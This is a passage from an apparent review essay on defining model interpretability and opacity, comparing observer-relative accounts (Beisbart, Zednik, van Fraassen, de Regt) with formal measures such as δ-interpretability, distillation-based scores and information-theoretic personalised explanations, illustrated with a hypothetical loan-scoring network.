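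Beisbart therefore defines opacity by how difficult it is to know and understand why an outcome arose. Knowing why is fairly easy for HadCM3. A scientist needs to know the starting state, the model's equations and that the program solves them accurately enough. Understanding why is much harder, because it includes being able to work out what would follow from slightly different assumptions, such as whether the sea would still have risen by 0.44 metres if the modellers had described clouds differently, or what they would have had to change to get 0.32.

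A scientist can answer the first of these questions by changing the program and running it again. But Beisbart cites a measurement in which even a low-resolution version of HadCM3 took about four hours to simulate one month on a single processor. At that speed, simulating the 110 years from 1990 to 2100 would take 220 days. That was an older processor, and large computers are far faster, but each new question still needs a new run. The second question is harder because the scientist would have to guess which change to try. In his final definition, Beisbart measures the difficulty for average scientists who have just built a simulation and run it for the first time. This is a version of the mixed view in which the definition specifies the standard observer.

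### One loan model, three observers

Zednik applied Humphreys's definition to machine learning, where opacity has an additional source because nobody chose the values of the model's weights. He stresses that a system is opaque only to some agent, never in itself, and that opacity consists in what the agent does not know. He also specifies what makes an element relevant, which the definition leaves open. An element is relevant if the agent can cite it to explain the system's output or some other element. It could be a weight, a concept the network has learned or a feature of the outside world, and different agents need different elements.

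Zednik identifies the agents using six roles from *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018). Suppose the bank has replaced its one-line program with a neural network trained on earlier loans. The network gives each applicant a risk score between 0 and 1, and the bank refuses anyone who scores above 0.5. The applicant from the earlier example scores 0.794. In Tomsett and colleagues' terms, she is a decision-subject, the developer is a creator and the regulator is an examiner. The teller who types in the application is an operator, the employee who decides based on the score is an executor, and earlier borrowers are data-subjects because the bank trained the network on their records.

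Some of these people need to know very little, and have no use for the weights. Zednik points out that a teller has to know the format for dates of birth to use such a system properly, and that an executor has to know that 0.794 is a high score.

The developer wants to be able to change the network's behaviour. Suppose she finds a node that calculates a number u from the applicant's home address, and that raising u from 0 to 1 adds 0.35 to the score. She now knows where to intervene. The regulator wants to know whether the network treats people born abroad as greater risks. A list of the network's inputs could mislead the regulator, because birthplace isn't one of them. Suppose the regulator gets birthplaces from another source, compares applicants with similar incomes and debts, and finds that u averages 0.8 for people born abroad and 0.2 for everyone else. The difference of 0.6 adds 0.21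 to the average score of people born abroad. The applicant wants to know what she can do, so she needs to know that repaying 6,000 of the 13,000 she owes would bring her score below 0.5.

The developer could know every weight in the network and still be unable to answer the regulator's question, because the answer depends on who lives where. Zednik makes the general point that, for many of the people involved, making a system transparent means examining the world it deals with rather than its internals.

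The inside of the model can still matter to the applicant. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, distinguishes what a person wants explained from what an explanation may draw on. An applicant may not care about nodes themselves but still need one to explain her refusal. If her value of u is 0.9, her address added 0.315 to her score. Without that addition, she would have scored 0.479, and the bank would have approved her.

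Tomsett and colleagues distinguish transparency from interpretability in a way that suits the mixed view. For them, transparency is how much information the system provides about its workings and training data, and interpretability is how much of the available information an agent gains and can use. A bank could publish all of its network's weights and so make the network more transparent, in this sense, without making it any more interpretable to the applicant. *GFGE*, a 2026 framework for explaining AI systems, also warns that a transparent model does not automatically meet the recipient's need.

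Roles are only a rough guide to what someone can understand, since a loan applicant may be a statistician. Zednik admits that two people with the same role may differ in training and background knowledge, and *Beyond expertise and roles* (2021) separates what people know from what they need to find out. The loan example also has the same weakness as Zhou and Danks's argument from people's goals, because the developer, regulator and applicant want to know different things.

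### Adding the question to the relation

Philosophers of science had already argued that explanations depend on questions. In *Pragmatics of Explanation*, van Fraassen (1980) argues that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, so a theory of explanation has to be a theory of why-questions. He represents a why-question by three things: the fact to be explained, the alternatives the asker has in mind, and a relation that determines which facts are relevant to an answer.

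The first two are familiar from Miller's example of the beetle and the spider. The third is needed because people can ask about the same fact and the same alternatives but want different kinds of reason. Normally a tower's height explains the length of its shadow, not the reverse. But in a story van Fraassen tells, a man built a tower so that its shadow would reach a particular terrace, so the shadow is part of a good answer to why that tower is so high.

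The applicant and the regulator can both ask why the bank refused this loan rather than approving it, and two different answers are true of the same decision, depending on which facts are relevant. The answer is her debts if the relevant facts are those she can change, and her address and its connection with birthplace if they are those that matter under anti-discrimination law.

*Explanation for Whom?* applies this idea to interpretability research. A developer and a regulator can read the same plot of how much each input contributed to a decision and disagree about whether it explains anything, even if neither has misread it. The paper recommends a single record for all audiences rather than a separate explanation for each. The record should answer several legitimate questions about a case, mark which answer belongs to which question, and show where the answers diverge. The paper calls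 this quality "hospitality". A hospitable record of the applicant's refusal would show her that repaying 6,000 would change the result, and that the result would also have been different without the contribution from her address. A letter that mentioned only her debts would be accurate but would leave out the effect of her address, which matters most to the regulator.

With the question added, the basic claim becomes "system S is interpretable to observer X, at time t, with respect to question Q". But one can accept Q and still try to leave out X. Barceló and colleagues did this by ranking classes of model separately for each question, according to how much computation any algorithm would need to answer it. So the fact that interpretability depends on the question does not by itself establish the relational account. Establishing it also requires showing that two observers with the same question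 and the same information still differ in what they understand.

### Intelligibility and skill

The philosopher Henk de Regt's *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017) gives an account of how this can happen. He calls a theory intelligible when it has qualities that help scientists use it, and which qualities help depends on the scientists' skills. For example, a theory that is easy to picture is useful to people who think well in pictures. Intelligibility therefore depends on both the theory's qualities and the scientists' skills, so it is not a property of the theory alone.

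De Regt also offers a test. A theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculations. In the kinetic theory, a gas consists of moving molecules, and heat makes them move faster. Someone who grasps this can see that heating a gas in a closed container increases the pressure, because the molecules hit the walls harder and more often. A student who can only put numbers into the gas equation may calculate the new pressure correctly and still fail the test.

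The early history of quantum mechanics, which de Regt discusses, contains something close to the reversal that the relational account predicts. In 1925 and 1926 physicists had two versions of the theory, Heisenberg's matrix mechanics and Schrödinger's wave mechanics, which turned out to be mathematically equivalent. Schrödinger disliked the matrix version because it offered nothing to visualise, while Heisenberg disliked Schrödinger's attempt to picture what happens inside an atom. The two men had similar training and wanted to explain the same phenomena. The case is imperfect because they also disagreed about what a physical theory should do, and because most physicists found wave mechanics easier to use. A mixed view would predict this general preference among observers with similar educations.

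De Regt's test is easier to pass than Beisbart's. Scientists who run a simulation many times with different settings often develop a feeling for it and can predict, for example, that raising a certain parameter will increase rainfall. By de Regt's standard, the model is then at least partly intelligible to them. Beisbart agrees that this experience helps to overcome opacity but points out that it mostly gives qualitative answers, and scientists often need numbers. The same program can therefore be intelligible to an experienced modeller by de Regt's standard but opaque by Beisbart's, and opaque to a new colleague by both.

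### Can an observer-dependent explanation be objective?

If understanding depends on the person who understands, anyone may seem free to decide what counts as an explanation. Räz describes two threats to the objectivity of explanations. One is radical dependence on the subject, where an explanation's success depends entirely on whether a particular person grasps it. The other is a lack of factivity, meaning the explanation is not fully true.

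Kitcher and Salmon raised a version of the first worry against van Fraassen in 1987. Van Fraassen lets the context determine which facts are relevant to a why-question, and they objected that without further limits almost anything could be relevant. An applicant who believes in astrology might regard her star sign as the relevant kind of fact, and a bank could then "explain" rejecting her by saying she is a Gemini. Beisbart has a related complaint about Humphreys's definition. If only the elements an agent cares about are relevant, nothing is opaque to an agent who cares about none of them.

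The usual reply is that a fact can be relational and still be objective. Whether a key fits a lock depends on both the key and the lock, but not on anyone's opinion. An experimenter could ask the applicant and the teller to predict the network's decisions on 50 altered applications. If she gets 46 right and he gets 27, the network's decisions are more predictable to her than to him. The regulator, the bank and the teller can all agree on this, and it's true whatever the applicant's own opinion is.

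This reply works well against the idea that observer-dependence makes understanding a matter of taste. It depends on distinguishing a person's abilities, which others can test, from her sense of having understood, which may be mistaken. It also partly answers Kitcher and Salmon. Räz argues that once someone has asked a sufficiently precise question, the facts about the model constrain the answer. If the applicant asks which applications similar to hers would succeed, the answer depends on where the network divides approvals from refusals, not on her star sign. She does have to decide what "similar" means, and repaying 6,000 may seem a smaller change than moving house to her but a larger one to another applicant, though neither can choose which applications the network approves.

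The reply does not say whose understanding should count. For scientific explanations, Räz appeals to the scientific community. People must be able to grasp an explanation in principle, after suitable training or with guidance, and the community decides by consensus whether an explanation meets this standard, although it can be divided or wrong. The standard is reasonable for climate models, whose users are scientists, but much less suitable for loans, because a bank can't expect its applicants to train as statisticians. When a law requires an "interpretable" model, somebody has to choose the observer, and that choice can't be derived from facts about the model. The test with 50 applications measures how well each person does, but not whether the applicant's score or the regulator's should count under the law.

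Factivity is the harder problem. A complete account of why the network refused the applicant would include its weights, its training data and every step of its training. That account would be true, but nobody could take it in. An explanation that a person can grasp has to leave things out, and often has to simplify in ways that are strictly false. Räz concludes that explanations need to be both graspable and true, and that these requirements are in tension. Rudin's proposal to use simple models avoids false explanations of the model, but Räz notes that a simple model may describe the world less accurately, which would be a different loss of truth. He adds that recent results suggest little or no such loss for data in tables, such as loan records.

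Telling people about the simplifications is only a partial solution. A layperson who does not know how a sketch differs from the full story may draw false conclusions from it, but a list of all the differences could overwhelm her as much as the full story would. Räz considers having an expert guide each person through the differences that matter to her, but admits that this is expensive. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes a cheaper option, a card listing which conclusions a reader may and may not draw from a given kind of explanation. A card's designers have to consider the reader's goals and background knowledge. One of the paper's two examples is a card for loan decisions.

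The reply about relational facts doesn't help here, because a false explanation can objectively improve an observer's predictions. The applicant might have made her 46 correct predictions using the old rule of thumb, if it happened to match the network on most applications. A relational account that measures only how well observers predict would count this as a success, so it must also require faithfulness whenever the question is how the system reached its decision.

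## One model taught by another: interpretability as the interpreter's improvement

A machine learning model is a more convenient observer than the applicant because the experimenter can copy it, give each copy a different explanation and measure how much each copy improves. Once the applicant has seen one explanation, the experimenter can't make her forget it before trying another.

### Fewer mistakes as a sign of understanding

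Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures*, made this improvement the definition of interpretability. Their observer, which they call the target model, may be a person, a linear model or a decision tree. It receives information through a procedure, which usually extracts something from a more complex model. In the version that Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2018) gave in *TIP*, a procedure is δ-interpretable relative to a target model M if it produces a model M′ of the same class such that

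e(M′) ≤ δ · e(M),

where e is the expected error on some task. Suppose a small decision tree wrongly predicts whether a borrower will repay in 20% of cases, and a procedure brings this down to 15%. The procedure is then 0.75-interpretable relative to that tree. Lower values are better, and a value above 1 means that the target got worse.

The condition about class requires a linear model to stay linear and prevents a small tree from turning into a copy of the complex network. Advice about weights or about which inputs to include can improve the linear model, but advice about how two inputs interact is useless because the model has no term for interactions. It isn't always clear whether a model has stayed in its class. In one example from Dhurandhar and colleagues, a linear model predicts people's healthcare costs from 32 groups of diagnoses. Adding 19 finer groups lowers its average error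 from 103.64% of mean spending to 95.83%, which gives δ = 0.925. They admit that the larger model does not belong to the same class by the standard mathematical measure, but count it as equally complex because experts still find it interpretable, so a definition that was supposed to work without human judgement relies on it here.

The two versions also apply the term to different things. In 2017 Dhurandhar and colleagues called the complex model δ-interpretable if a suitable procedure existed, and in 2018 they applied the term to the procedure. One of their later experiments shows why the procedure matters. They used a large network that classifies small photographs to try to improve a network about a fifth of its size, which had an accuracy of 73.15% on its own. In one procedure, the small network trained again on the same pictures, with more weight on those whose correct label the large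 network was confident about. This raised its accuracy to 76.27%, so δ was 0.88. The other procedure was distillation, which trained the small network to reproduce the large network's output probabilities. This lowered its accuracy to 65.84%, so δ was 1.27.

### Engineers, smells and handwritten digits

The target can also be a person. Dhurandhar and colleagues gave a semiconductor engineer a short list of rules, based on thousands of measurements for each of 8,926 wafers. The rules led him to a problem with some gas flows. After he fixed it, the share of wafers within specification rose from 80% to 81%, so the share outside fell from 20% to 19% and δ was 0.95. This example illustrates the definition well but is weak evidence for anything else, because the researchers report on only one engineer and do not say what he would have found without the rules.

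An experiment on smell used a linear model as the target. Almost 50 people had rated the smells of hundreds of molecules, and the models had to predict which ones were pleasant. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, was wrong in 24% of cases, and a sparse linear model in 32%. Using the forest's confidence to weight each example reduced the linear model's error to 26%, giving δ = 0.81. Experts said the linear model's five most important inputs described the molecule's shape and how charge moves within it, which prompted further studies.

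In their third experiment, Dhurandhar and colleagues tested whether a better model is also a better teacher. They trained five networks to recognise handwritten digits, with between 25,000 and 1.2 million parameters, and used each to help train a network with about 8,000. The largest teacher was the most accurate, but the student improved most with the second smallest, which had about 50,000 parameters (δ = 0.95, against 0.98 for the largest). The largest network was almost completely confident about nearly 98% of the images, so it gave them almost equal weights, and the student couldn't learn from these which images were harder. The researchers point out that a different procedure might have got more out of the largest network.

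Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) found something similar with much larger models in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, where they distilled language models into students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. On mathematical problems, teachers' average performance had a rank correlation of −0.01 with their students' average performance. But a teacher that had not been trained on the task could lower a student's performance by up to 40%.

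Which target model benefits more can also depend on the measure of error. On data about home-equity loans, Dhurandhar and colleagues used a complex model to help a decision tree and a naive Bayes classifier, which combines the evidence from each input as if the inputs were independent. Naive Bayes gained slightly more in accuracy (δ = 0.97, against 0.98 for the tree), but the tree gained more in how well it ranked borrowers by risk (0.96, against 0.99 for naive Bayes). These differences are too small to be strong evidence, especially without error bars, but they show how the definition can depend on what the observer wants to know, through the choice of error measure.

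### Improving at a task without learning about the teacher

The experts in the study of smell learned something about molecules, and perhaps nothing about the random forest. The definition does not distinguish learning about the subject from learning about the model. Its general form doesn't even require a complex model, and Dhurandhar and colleagues allow the helpful information to come from an oracle.

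Suppose the bank's network is wrong about 10 of 100 borrowers and the small tree is wrong about 20, including 5 of the network's 10. The two models then disagree about 15 + 5 = 20 borrowers. A procedure reduces the tree's mistakes to 15, of which 2 are also the network's, so the models now disagree about 13 + 8 = 21 borrowers. The procedure is 0.75-interpretable, although the tree now predicts the network's decisions slightly less accurately.

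An observer can also learn a great deal about a system and get worse at the task. If the network were wrong about 30 borrowers and the tree learned to reproduce its decisions exactly, the tree's errors would rise from 20 to 30, and δ would be 1.5. A regulator looking for the network's mistakes would find such a tree very useful. Dhurandhar and colleagues compare this case to a teacher who is "interpretable but bad". But a procedure that scrambled the tree would also give a value above 1, so we cannot tell from δ whether the tree learned anything.

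Research on distillation shows that how much a student model improves often doesn't correspond to how well it learns to match its teacher. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) distinguishes a student's fidelity, meaning how well it matches the teacher's predictions, from its performance on new data. Even students with enough capacity to match their teachers perfectly often made very different predictions. In one experiment, adding artificially generated images to the training data brought the student closer to its teacher but made it less accurate.

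Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, went further and removed the teacher's information. They trained over 4,000 models on images, sound and text. Some students learned from the correct labels together with a real teacher's probabilities. For others, they replaced the teacher's probabilities with a uniform distribution, which gives every class the same probability whatever the input. These students still often improved the most, probably because the uniform target discouraged overconfidence. Under the general definition, training with the uniform distribution counts as a more interpretable procedure than training with the real teacher.

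Mason-Williams and colleagues tested whether students had learned anything from a real teacher by comparing the students' agreement with the teacher to that of models trained without it. The students' agreement was often only slightly higher. Where the difference was substantial, it was usually larger on inputs the teacher got wrong than on those it got right. Shared mistakes are good evidence that a student has learned about its particular teacher, because two models can agree on correct answers just by both learning the task.

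*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that students' gains correlated strongly with their agreement with the teacher when training data were scarce, though the agreement was never complete. But Ramesh and colleagues found no significant correlation on mathematical problems, and students that did well did not necessarily reproduce the teacher's reasoning. Improvement is therefore an unreliable sign that an observer has learned about the system.

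Dhurandhar and colleagues required improvement at a task because otherwise anything could count as an explanation of anything else. Their formula can keep that requirement and still measure learning about the system if the task is to predict the complex model's outputs. They use this task in one of their own examples, where a method for turning a random forest into a decision tree raised the tree's agreement with the forest from 0.85 to 0.94. Disagreement fell from 0.15 to 0.06, so δ was 0.4. In the example with 100 borrowers, the same task would give a δ of 21/20, or 1.05, instead of 0.75.

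Pan and Zhang (2021), in *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models*, dropped the requirement that the interpreter improve. They call system B δ-interpretable by system A on an input if the two systems' outputs differ by less than δ, which here is a distance rather than a ratio of errors. If the intermediate results are visible, A must also have a result close to each of B's, in the same order. This second condition brings the definition closer to faithfulness. But both conditions equate understanding with agreement, even though a doctor can understand exactly how a colleague reached a diagnosis and still think it is wrong.

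### Information about another model's decisions

Mukhopadhyay (2018), in *A Theory of Diagnostic Interpretation in Supervised Classification*, allowed for such disagreement. A radiologist can explain to a colleague why she thinks a calcification is cancerous, and he can follow her even if he disagrees, because both of them divide the image into the same anatomical parts. Mukhopadhyay treated interpretation as communication of this kind between a known model A and a black box B. A asks B for its decisions and adjusts itself to match them, and the correct diagnoses play no part. The interpretability of B to A is

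I(A←B) = (H_before − H_after) / H_before,

where H is the uncertainty about B's decision boundary, the border between inputs that get different answers.

In a toy example with 34 small images, A and B initially disagree about 4. Mukhopadhyay takes the entropy of whether they agree, which is 0.52 bits. Correcting A on those 4 images lowers the entropy to zero, so I = 1. The entropy would also have been zero if the models had disagreed about every image, a result that makes sense only for an observer who knows to reverse A's answers.

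The score also depends on which inputs the observer tries. In a simulation, a linear model learned to match a neural network that decided which of two squares was larger. The linear model reached a score of 1 within two rounds of corrections in all ten runs. But Mukhopadhyay considered only 4,068 of the 2²⁵⁶ possible images, and reported a lower bound of about 3.5 × 10⁻⁷⁴ on confidence in the interpretation.

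Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Interpretability by generalized distillation in Supervised Classification*, kept the ratio but defined H differently. A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into cells and gives each cell a class. With c classes and C cells, there are at most

H = c^C

ways to label the cells, and they call this number the model's entropy. The uncertainty before interpretation is H_B, and afterwards it is H_B − H_A, or zero if H_A is larger. So

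I(A←B) = [H_B − max(0, H_B − H_A)] / H_B = min(1, H_A/H_B).

If there are two classes, and B has four cells and A has two, then B has 2⁴ = 16 possible labellings and A has 2² = 4. After interpretation, 12 remain, so the interpretability of B to A is (16 − 12)/16 = 0.25.

This "entropy" is a count of labellings, not Shannon's measure of uncertainty. If all labellings were equally likely, Shannon's entropy would be log₂ 16 = 4 bits for B and log₂ 4 = 2 bits for A, and the ratio would be 0.5 instead of 0.25. The difference is much larger with ten classes, nine cells in A and ten in B, where the ratio of counts is 0.1 but the ratio in bits is 0.9. Agarwal and colleagues say that a value of 0.9 means A can match 90% of B's decision boundary. That is hard to reconcile with their formula, which gives only 0.1 in this example.

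A more basic problem is that the formula doesn't measure whether A has learned anything. Any interpreter with at least as many labellings as the target gets the maximum score, whether it is a copy or an unrelated network of the same size. The formula also leaves out the shape of the cells. Suppose B divides a square into four equal horizontal strips, labelled yes, no, yes and no, while A can only divide it into four vertical strips. Both have 16 labellings, so by the formula B is perfectly interpretable to A, but however A labels its strips, it will match B on exactly half of the square. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this omission and planned to include shape in later work.

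Their experiments do train A on B's outputs and compare A's predictions before and after, but they use a third definition of entropy here. For each example, they take −log₂ of the difference between the probability A gives to the class it rates most likely and the probability it gives to the class B predicts. If the models agree, the difference is zero and the result is infinite, so the calculations must have included some adjustment that the formula omits. The scores therefore call for some caution. In one case, a decision tree matched a network better on handwritten digits than on pictures of clothes, yet its interpretability score was lower for the digits.

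One comparison still suggests that interpretability depends on what the interpreter can access, as a relational account predicts. Agarwal and colleagues trained a network to recognise actions in photographs, such as holding an umbrella, and used networks of the same design as interpreters. The interpreters differed only in what they were shown. Some were shown only the part of each picture with the person and the object, and others a corner of the same size. Accuracy was about 70% in every case, but the score was higher for the interpreters shown the relevant part.

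### Removing the human but keeping the observer

Agarwal and colleagues think they have removed human bias from interpretability. People who judge an explanation bring their own expectations to it, and a policy-maker choosing a model for use in medicine or law needs an estimate that doesn't depend on who was on the panel. Anyone who repeats the calculation with the same two models and data should get about the same answer. This repeatability is an advantage over asking people for their impressions, but the measure still depends on an observer, which is now A.

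Somebody also has to choose A, the interpreter. Agarwal and colleagues recognise this as a source of bias and suggest using a group of different models. But the choice of group matters too. In their test on digits and clothes, a group of three simple models interpreted a neural network better than more complicated groups did. That result is also hard to reconcile with their theoretical formula, on which a richer interpreter should never score lower.

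The theoretical formula is relational only in the way that "taller than" is. Each person has a height of their own, and the comparison follows from the two heights. The score, min(1, H_A/H_B), likewise follows from two counts, each belonging to one model. Whichever model is the interpreter, a target with more labellings never scores higher than one with fewer. The two tie at the maximum score if the interpreter has at least as many labellings as either target. Someone with an intrinsic account could therefore leave out A, rank models by H_B and lose very little.

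If interpretability is defined by how much the interpreter improves, two interpreters can rank the same teachers in opposite orders. For example, one teacher might have learned that loans go well when exactly one of two partners has a job, a rule that suits a small decision tree but not a linear model. Another might have learned good weights for sixty inputs, which a linear model can use but a small tree cannot. The tree would improve more with the first teacher and the linear model with the second, although no human judgement enters the comparison.

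Results for trees and linear models apply to people only if those models resemble people in the relevant ways. Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest that simple models could serve as lower bounds on what humans can handle, and note that experts may take in more detail than others. Mukhopadhyay left open whether calculated interpretability would correlate with radiologists' perceptions. *Mathematical Foundation of Interpretable Equivariant Surrogate Models* (2025) instead defines the observer mathematically, as a set of permitted translations between kinds of data and a scale. The scale gives each building block of a model a positive number representing how much stress the observer feels in dealing with it.

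## Explanations for a particular user: interpretability as reduced uncertainty

A mathematical description of an observer can also represent a person. A loan officer who already knows an applicant's income learns nothing from an explanation of the credit score that only repeats it. In *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Personalized Explainable Machine Learning*, Jung and Nardelli (2020) measured how much an explanation adds to what its recipient already knows. They started from the observation that a linear model with a few inputs can be perfectly interpretable to someone who studied machine learning at university and a black box to someone who never learned linear algebra.

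### What an explanation adds

Each case has features x = (x₁, …, xₙ), such as an applicant's income and savings, and the model turns them into a prediction ŷ. The user has a summary u of the case, a number that stands for her understanding of it. It could be her own rough estimate of the prediction, or something she notices, such as the spacing of the eyes in a photograph of a face. An explanation e is any further quantity that helps her understand the prediction. All of these vary from case to case, and the explanation's value is the conditional mutual information

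I(e; ŷ | u) = H(ŷ | u) − H(ŷ | u, e).

This is an information gain like the 0.531 bits that the applicant got from her rule of thumb, but it starts from the uncertainty of someone who already has u. The best explanation e* is the one with the highest value in a permitted set F:

I(e*; ŷ | u) = sup I(e; ŷ | u), taken over all e in F.

To get from this definition to an algorithm, Jung and Nardelli assume that the features follow a joint normal distribution with mean zero, and that the prediction and the user's summary are both weighted sums of them. An explanation reveals the values of at most s features, and we can call the revealed set S. The entropy of a normal variable depends only on its variance, so

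I(e; ŷ | u) = ½ log₂ [σ²(ŷ | u) / σ²(ŷ | u, S)],

where σ²(ŷ | u) is the variance that the prediction still has for someone who knows u. The explanation affects only the variance in the denominator, so the best set is the one that makes it smallest. That variance is also the smallest mean squared error anyone can achieve by estimating ŷ from a weighted sum of u and the revealed features. The task is therefore to

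minimise the mean of (ŷ − αu − Σ βᵢxᵢ)², with at most s of the βᵢ different from zero.

This is sparse regression, which statisticians also use to fit short linear models. The features with non-zero weights make up the explanation. In practice, the algorithm takes the mean over a sample of cases for which the user has supplied her summary. An exact search soon becomes impractical, since there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 features from 100. The Lasso, a standard shortcut, replaces the limit on the number of non-zero weights with a penalty on the weights' total size, λΣ|βᵢ|. It can find the same solution if the features are only weakly correlated with each other and with u.

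### One model, three best explanations

Suppose a bank's model gives applicants the score ŷ = 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, where x₁ measures income, x₂ savings and x₃ years in the current job. Each feature has a variance of 1 and is independent of the others (which is unrealistic but keeps the arithmetic short). The variance of the score is then 9 + 4 + 1 = 14.

Ana knows the applicant's income, which leaves a variance of 4 + 1 = 5. Learning the savings would reduce it to 1, so she would gain ½ log₂ 5 = 1.16 bits. Learning the years in the job would give her only 0.16 bits. Ben knows the savings, which leaves a variance of 10. He would gain ½ log₂ 10 = 1.66 bits from the income and 0.08 bits from the years in the job. The best one-feature explanation of the same model is therefore savings for Ana and income for Ben.

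In 2018, Chen and colleagues proposed choosing explanations by the unconditional mutual information I(e; ŷ), which leaves out the user's knowledge. By that measure, income is the best explanation for everyone, even though it gives 0.74 bits of information about the prediction to someone who knows nothing about the applicant and none to Ana.

Carla has only a general impression of the applicant, which counts all three features equally, u = x₁ + x₂ + x₃. Because ŷ = 2u + x₁ − x₃, she needs only the difference between income and years in the job to work out ŷ. Learning the applicant's savings would not reduce her uncertainty about ŷ, while learning either income or years in the job would reduce it by exactly 1 bit. For Carla, years in the job, which has the smallest weight, is therefore as good an explanation as income, which has the largest. Nobody could tell this from the model's weights alone.

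Ana gains 1.16 bits from the savings only if she knows how scores depend on savings, and measuring her gain by mutual information assumes that she does. In these calculations, the three users differ in what they know about the applicant, but not in what they know about the model or how well they can calculate. So the difference that Jung and Nardelli started from, between people with and without training in algebra, affects the results only to the extent that it changes u.

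In their one experiment, the model predicts the brightness of a pixel in an aerial photograph of Helsinki from nearby pixels. This experiment does not involve a person either. The average brightness of the nearby pixels stands in for the user, because they think someone experienced in image processing might consider it a reasonable summary.

### Restating the prediction

If F contained every possible explanation, the best one would be the prediction itself. Telling an applicant that the bank refused her removes all her uncertainty about whether it did, and no explanation can remove more. For a continuous score like the one above, the gain would be infinite.

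Jung and Nardelli can reply that F should not contain every explanation. They choose F as a compromise between comprehensibility, informativeness and the amount of computation needed, and their algorithm allows only small sets of features. This rules out a plain restatement of the score, but the mutual information then does not measure comprehensibility. Only the limit s accounts for it, and s is a count of features much like those people use to rank linear models. Someone could set a different limit for each user, but the formula does not help to choose it.

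An explanation that shows only features can still reveal the prediction. Suppose a bank shows approved applicants their income and refused applicants their savings. Anyone who notices the pattern can tell the decision from which feature appears, whatever its value. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) defines a test for this problem, which it calls label leakage. A feature selection method passes if, given the values of the selected features, knowing that the method selected them doesn't change the probability of any label.

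Jung and Nardelli's algorithm avoids this kind of leakage because it chooses one set of features for each user and keeps it for every case. Methods that build each explanation around the predicted class are more prone to it. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that such a method can leave out features that count against the predicted class, and so make the class look more likely than it is. Restricting F and testing for leakage is a good answer to the objection about trivial explanations.

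### Training a model for one user

Zhang, Karakasidis and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Empirical Risk Minimization*, dropped the separate explanation and changed the model to suit the user. Jung was also part of this group. They define the subjective explainability of a model h as

E(h | u) = C − H(h | u),

where H(h | u) is the entropy of the model's predictions for someone who knows u. The constant C has no deeper meaning, and they set it so that a model trained in the ordinary way scores zero. "Empirical risk" is a model's average error on its training data, L(h), which ordinary training minimises. Explainable empirical risk minimization instead minimises

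L(h) + λH(h | u),

where a larger λ puts more emphasis on explainability. For linear models they use the conditional variance in place of the entropy, since both rise and fall together. The quantity to minimise, summed over the training cases, is then

(y − w·x)² + λ(w·x − αu)²,

where y is the correct answer, w·x the model's prediction and αu the best estimate of that prediction from the user's signal.

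Suppose the correct credit scores are exactly 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, and the bank trains separate models for Ana and Ben, with λ = 1. The penalty halves the weight of every feature the user does not know.

| Model | Variance left for Ana | Variance left for Ben | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| For Ana: 3x₁ + x₂ + 0.5x₃ | 1.25 | 9.25 | 1.25 |
| For Ben: 1.5x₁ + 2x₂ + 0.5x₃ | 4.25 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

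Ana's model reduces uncertainty by 1 bit for Ana but only 0.06 bits for Ben. Ben's model reduces it by 1 bit for Ben and 0.12 bits for Ana. Each therefore finds their own model more explainable, so their rankings of the two models are reversed, as the relational account predicts. The models have the same form and number of terms, so neither sparsity nor size could explain the reversal.

Zhang and colleagues tried the method on tweets that people had rated as hate speech, offensive language or neither. A tweet counted as inappropriate if most raters had called it hate speech or offensive. To represent a user who associates hate speech with certain keywords, they set the user signal to 1 if the tweet contained at least one of the five most frequent words in inappropriate tweets, and 0 otherwise. They built a decision tree that first split on the signal, then used a separate tree, at most two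 yes-or-no questions deep, for each value. They reasoned that each question adds at most one bit of entropy, so the user's remaining uncertainty could not exceed 2 bits. The tree classified 92.9% of the test tweets correctly.

That is a respectable accuracy, but we learn little about explainability from the experiment. The classifier has only two answers, so nobody can have more than 1 bit of uncertainty about its answer. A limit of 2 bits would therefore admit any such classifier, including an enormous neural network. The limit on the tree's depth kept it simple, but depth is a feature of the model's form. The user was also hypothetical, because the keywords came from the labelled data and nobody was asked to predict what the tree would do.

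### A classifier that always gives the same answer

If a classifier labels every tweet inappropriate, no user is uncertain about its output. The conditional entropy of that output is zero for every user, so the classifier's subjective explainability is as high as possible.

This isn't just a strange special case, because the method works by moving models in that direction. For a linear model with one feature x, Zhang and colleagues show that a ceiling η on the entropy is equivalent to a ceiling on the feature's weight:

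|w| ≤ e^η / σ(x | u),

where σ(x | u) is the standard deviation of x for someone who knows u. If the user can estimate x well, the model may use it freely. If she can't, the model has to give it less weight. As η falls, the weight approaches zero, and the model ends up making the same prediction for everyone.

Zhang and colleagues respond that training also penalises errors, and that λ sets the balance between accuracy and explainability. They add that a signal closely related to the correct answers can improve a model, because it brings in the user's expertise, while a poor signal can make the model less accurate. This is a satisfactory defence of the training method, but a weaker defence of C − H(h | u) as a definition of explainability. Under that definition, a bank that refuses every applicant has a perfectly explainable policy because its decisions are perfectly predictable, even though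 an applicant may have no idea why the bank adopted the policy.

The measure also does not account for what the user expects. A detector that flagged exactly the tweets with *none* of the five keywords would have zero entropy given u, just like one that flagged exactly the tweets with at least one. Someone who sees the keywords as signs of hate speech would find the reversed detector baffling, at least until she worked out the pattern. Zhang and colleagues want models that conform to the user's intuition, but by this they mean only that tweets with similar signals should get similar predictions.

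### Reducing a user to a signal

Two people with the same u are the same observer in this framework. A linguist and a teenager who look for the same five words would count as one user, whatever else they know.

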